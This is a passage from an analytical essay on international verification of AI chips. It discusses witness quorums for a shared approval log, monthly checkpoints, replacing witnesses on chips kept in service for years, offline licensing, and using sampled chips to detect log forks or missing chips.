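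How much a hostile witness can do depends on how often chips need the log. If they need it only once for each approval, a blocked log stops new approvals but approved work continues. If they also need a fresh checkpoint every month, a blocked log stops every chip within a month. Monthly checkpoints make cheating hardest because they prevent a state from quietly staying on old rules, but they also give witnesses the most leverage.

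Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could find a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. A quorum handles this better than unanimity does, because with the five-state list, one state's refusal would not block an update. But the American and Chinese governments, for instance, would each have to accept that any two of the other four states could stop their data centres by refusing to sign.

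Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback that would soften the threat. A chip whose rules have expired would drop to a permanent set of basic permissions instead of shutting down. Small clusters could still run anything, and work that the authorities had once approved could continue indefinitely. States might then tolerate a foreign veto over frontier research, knowing that hospitals and banks would keep running. But the fallback would be very hard to build in early versions. They say nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation. The fallback would also help a state that wanted to keep using the old permissions.

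Secrecy is another source of resistance. A ruleset can be public, but a defence ministry won't publish the details of its workloads. The log could hold only hashes of those details, and witnesses could still cosign it. Other states would then see that an approval existed but couldn't tell whether it was for a forbidden run. A log of approvals for individual workloads therefore needs someone all sides trust to read the details, who would be much harder to find than a witness.

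### Replacing witnesses inside a chip

A browser maker can send out a new list of trusted logs in a software update. AI chips are harder to update because many sit in isolated data centres and some owners would prefer never to update them. Chips also stay in use for years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches, and owners can use chips for other work long after that.

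Suppose a chip leaves the factory with a fixed list of 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, and each witness has a 10 per cent chance of closing for good in any year. Each witness then has a 66 per cent chance of lasting four years, and the chance that at least 10 do is 58 per cent. If fewer than 10 are left, the chip can never accept another approval. If the states replaced closed witnesses once a year, the chance of keeping a quorum for all four years would be about 99 per cent.

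The witness list therefore has to be changeable, and whoever can change it controls the log. Petrie and Aarne let an update alter the list of approvers. If the approvers could alter the witness list in the same way, they could appoint friendly witnesses and then split the log. It would be safer for chips to accept a new list only if it is in the log with the old quorum's cosignatures. The states would have to replace a failing witness while ten others were still running, because fewer than ten could not cosign a new list.

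Internet operators have tried something similar with the DNSSEC root key, which is stored in software all over the world. ICANN planned to replace it for the first time in October 2017, but delayed the change for a year when data suggested that a significant number of servers hadn't picked up the new key. It made the change in October 2018 with little disruption. The operators of those servers wanted the change to succeed, whereas the owner of an isolated data centre might want a similar change to fail.

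Isolating a chip doesn't by itself defeat the log. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists offline licensing as one of its four main mechanisms, and Petrie and Aarne note that licences can arrive by any channel, including a one-way link that lets no data out. The proof, the checkpoint and the cosignatures could travel the same way. But a chip that stays offline with an old list of witnesses still trusts all of them, including some that have since closed and whose keys a thief or a state may have. An expiry date on each list would limit this risk if the chip has a clock its owner can't turn back.

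### Chips as witnesses for one another

If too few organisations can serve as witnesses, the chips themselves might do so. Each guarantee processor already holds a secret key, can check signatures and could store its last checkpoint. Millions of chips in dozens of countries could cosign for one another, and the CoSi experiments suggest that collecting thousands of signatures takes seconds.

Chips acting as witnesses would be far less independent than one would expect from their number. Most advanced AI chips come from a few designers, and a single flaw or hostile firmware update could corrupt every chip of the same model. Google's firmware similarly controls all 15 of its witness devices. The factory also gives each chip its identity, so whoever controls the factory could register chips that don't exist. Aarne and Petrie's plan for joint oversight of production, with inspectors from each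 bloc on site, would make that harder.

Geography is the other obstacle, because the United States hosts well over a third of the world's AI computing. If every chip counted equally, it could always split the log or block it. Giving each country equal weight would remove that advantage, but each country's chips would then amount to a single witness controlled by whoever owns the data centres.

Chips may be more useful as evidence of a fork than as voting witnesses. A chip that has accepted a forked checkpoint holds proof of the fork until its memory is erased. Inspectors could ask randomly chosen chips for their latest checkpoint and compare it with the public log. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one new device in 1,000 for tampering, which gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The same sampling rate would almost certainly expose a fork shown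 to 10,000 chips, and a large training run may need more chips than that.

A state with something to hide would try to keep those chips from the inspectors, probably by reporting them lost. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem and propose refusing licences to chips that have disappeared. If chips needed a fresh checkpoint every month, the missing ones would stop working without anyone having to identify them, unless the state could keep finding a quorum of witnesses to cosign its private version of the log.
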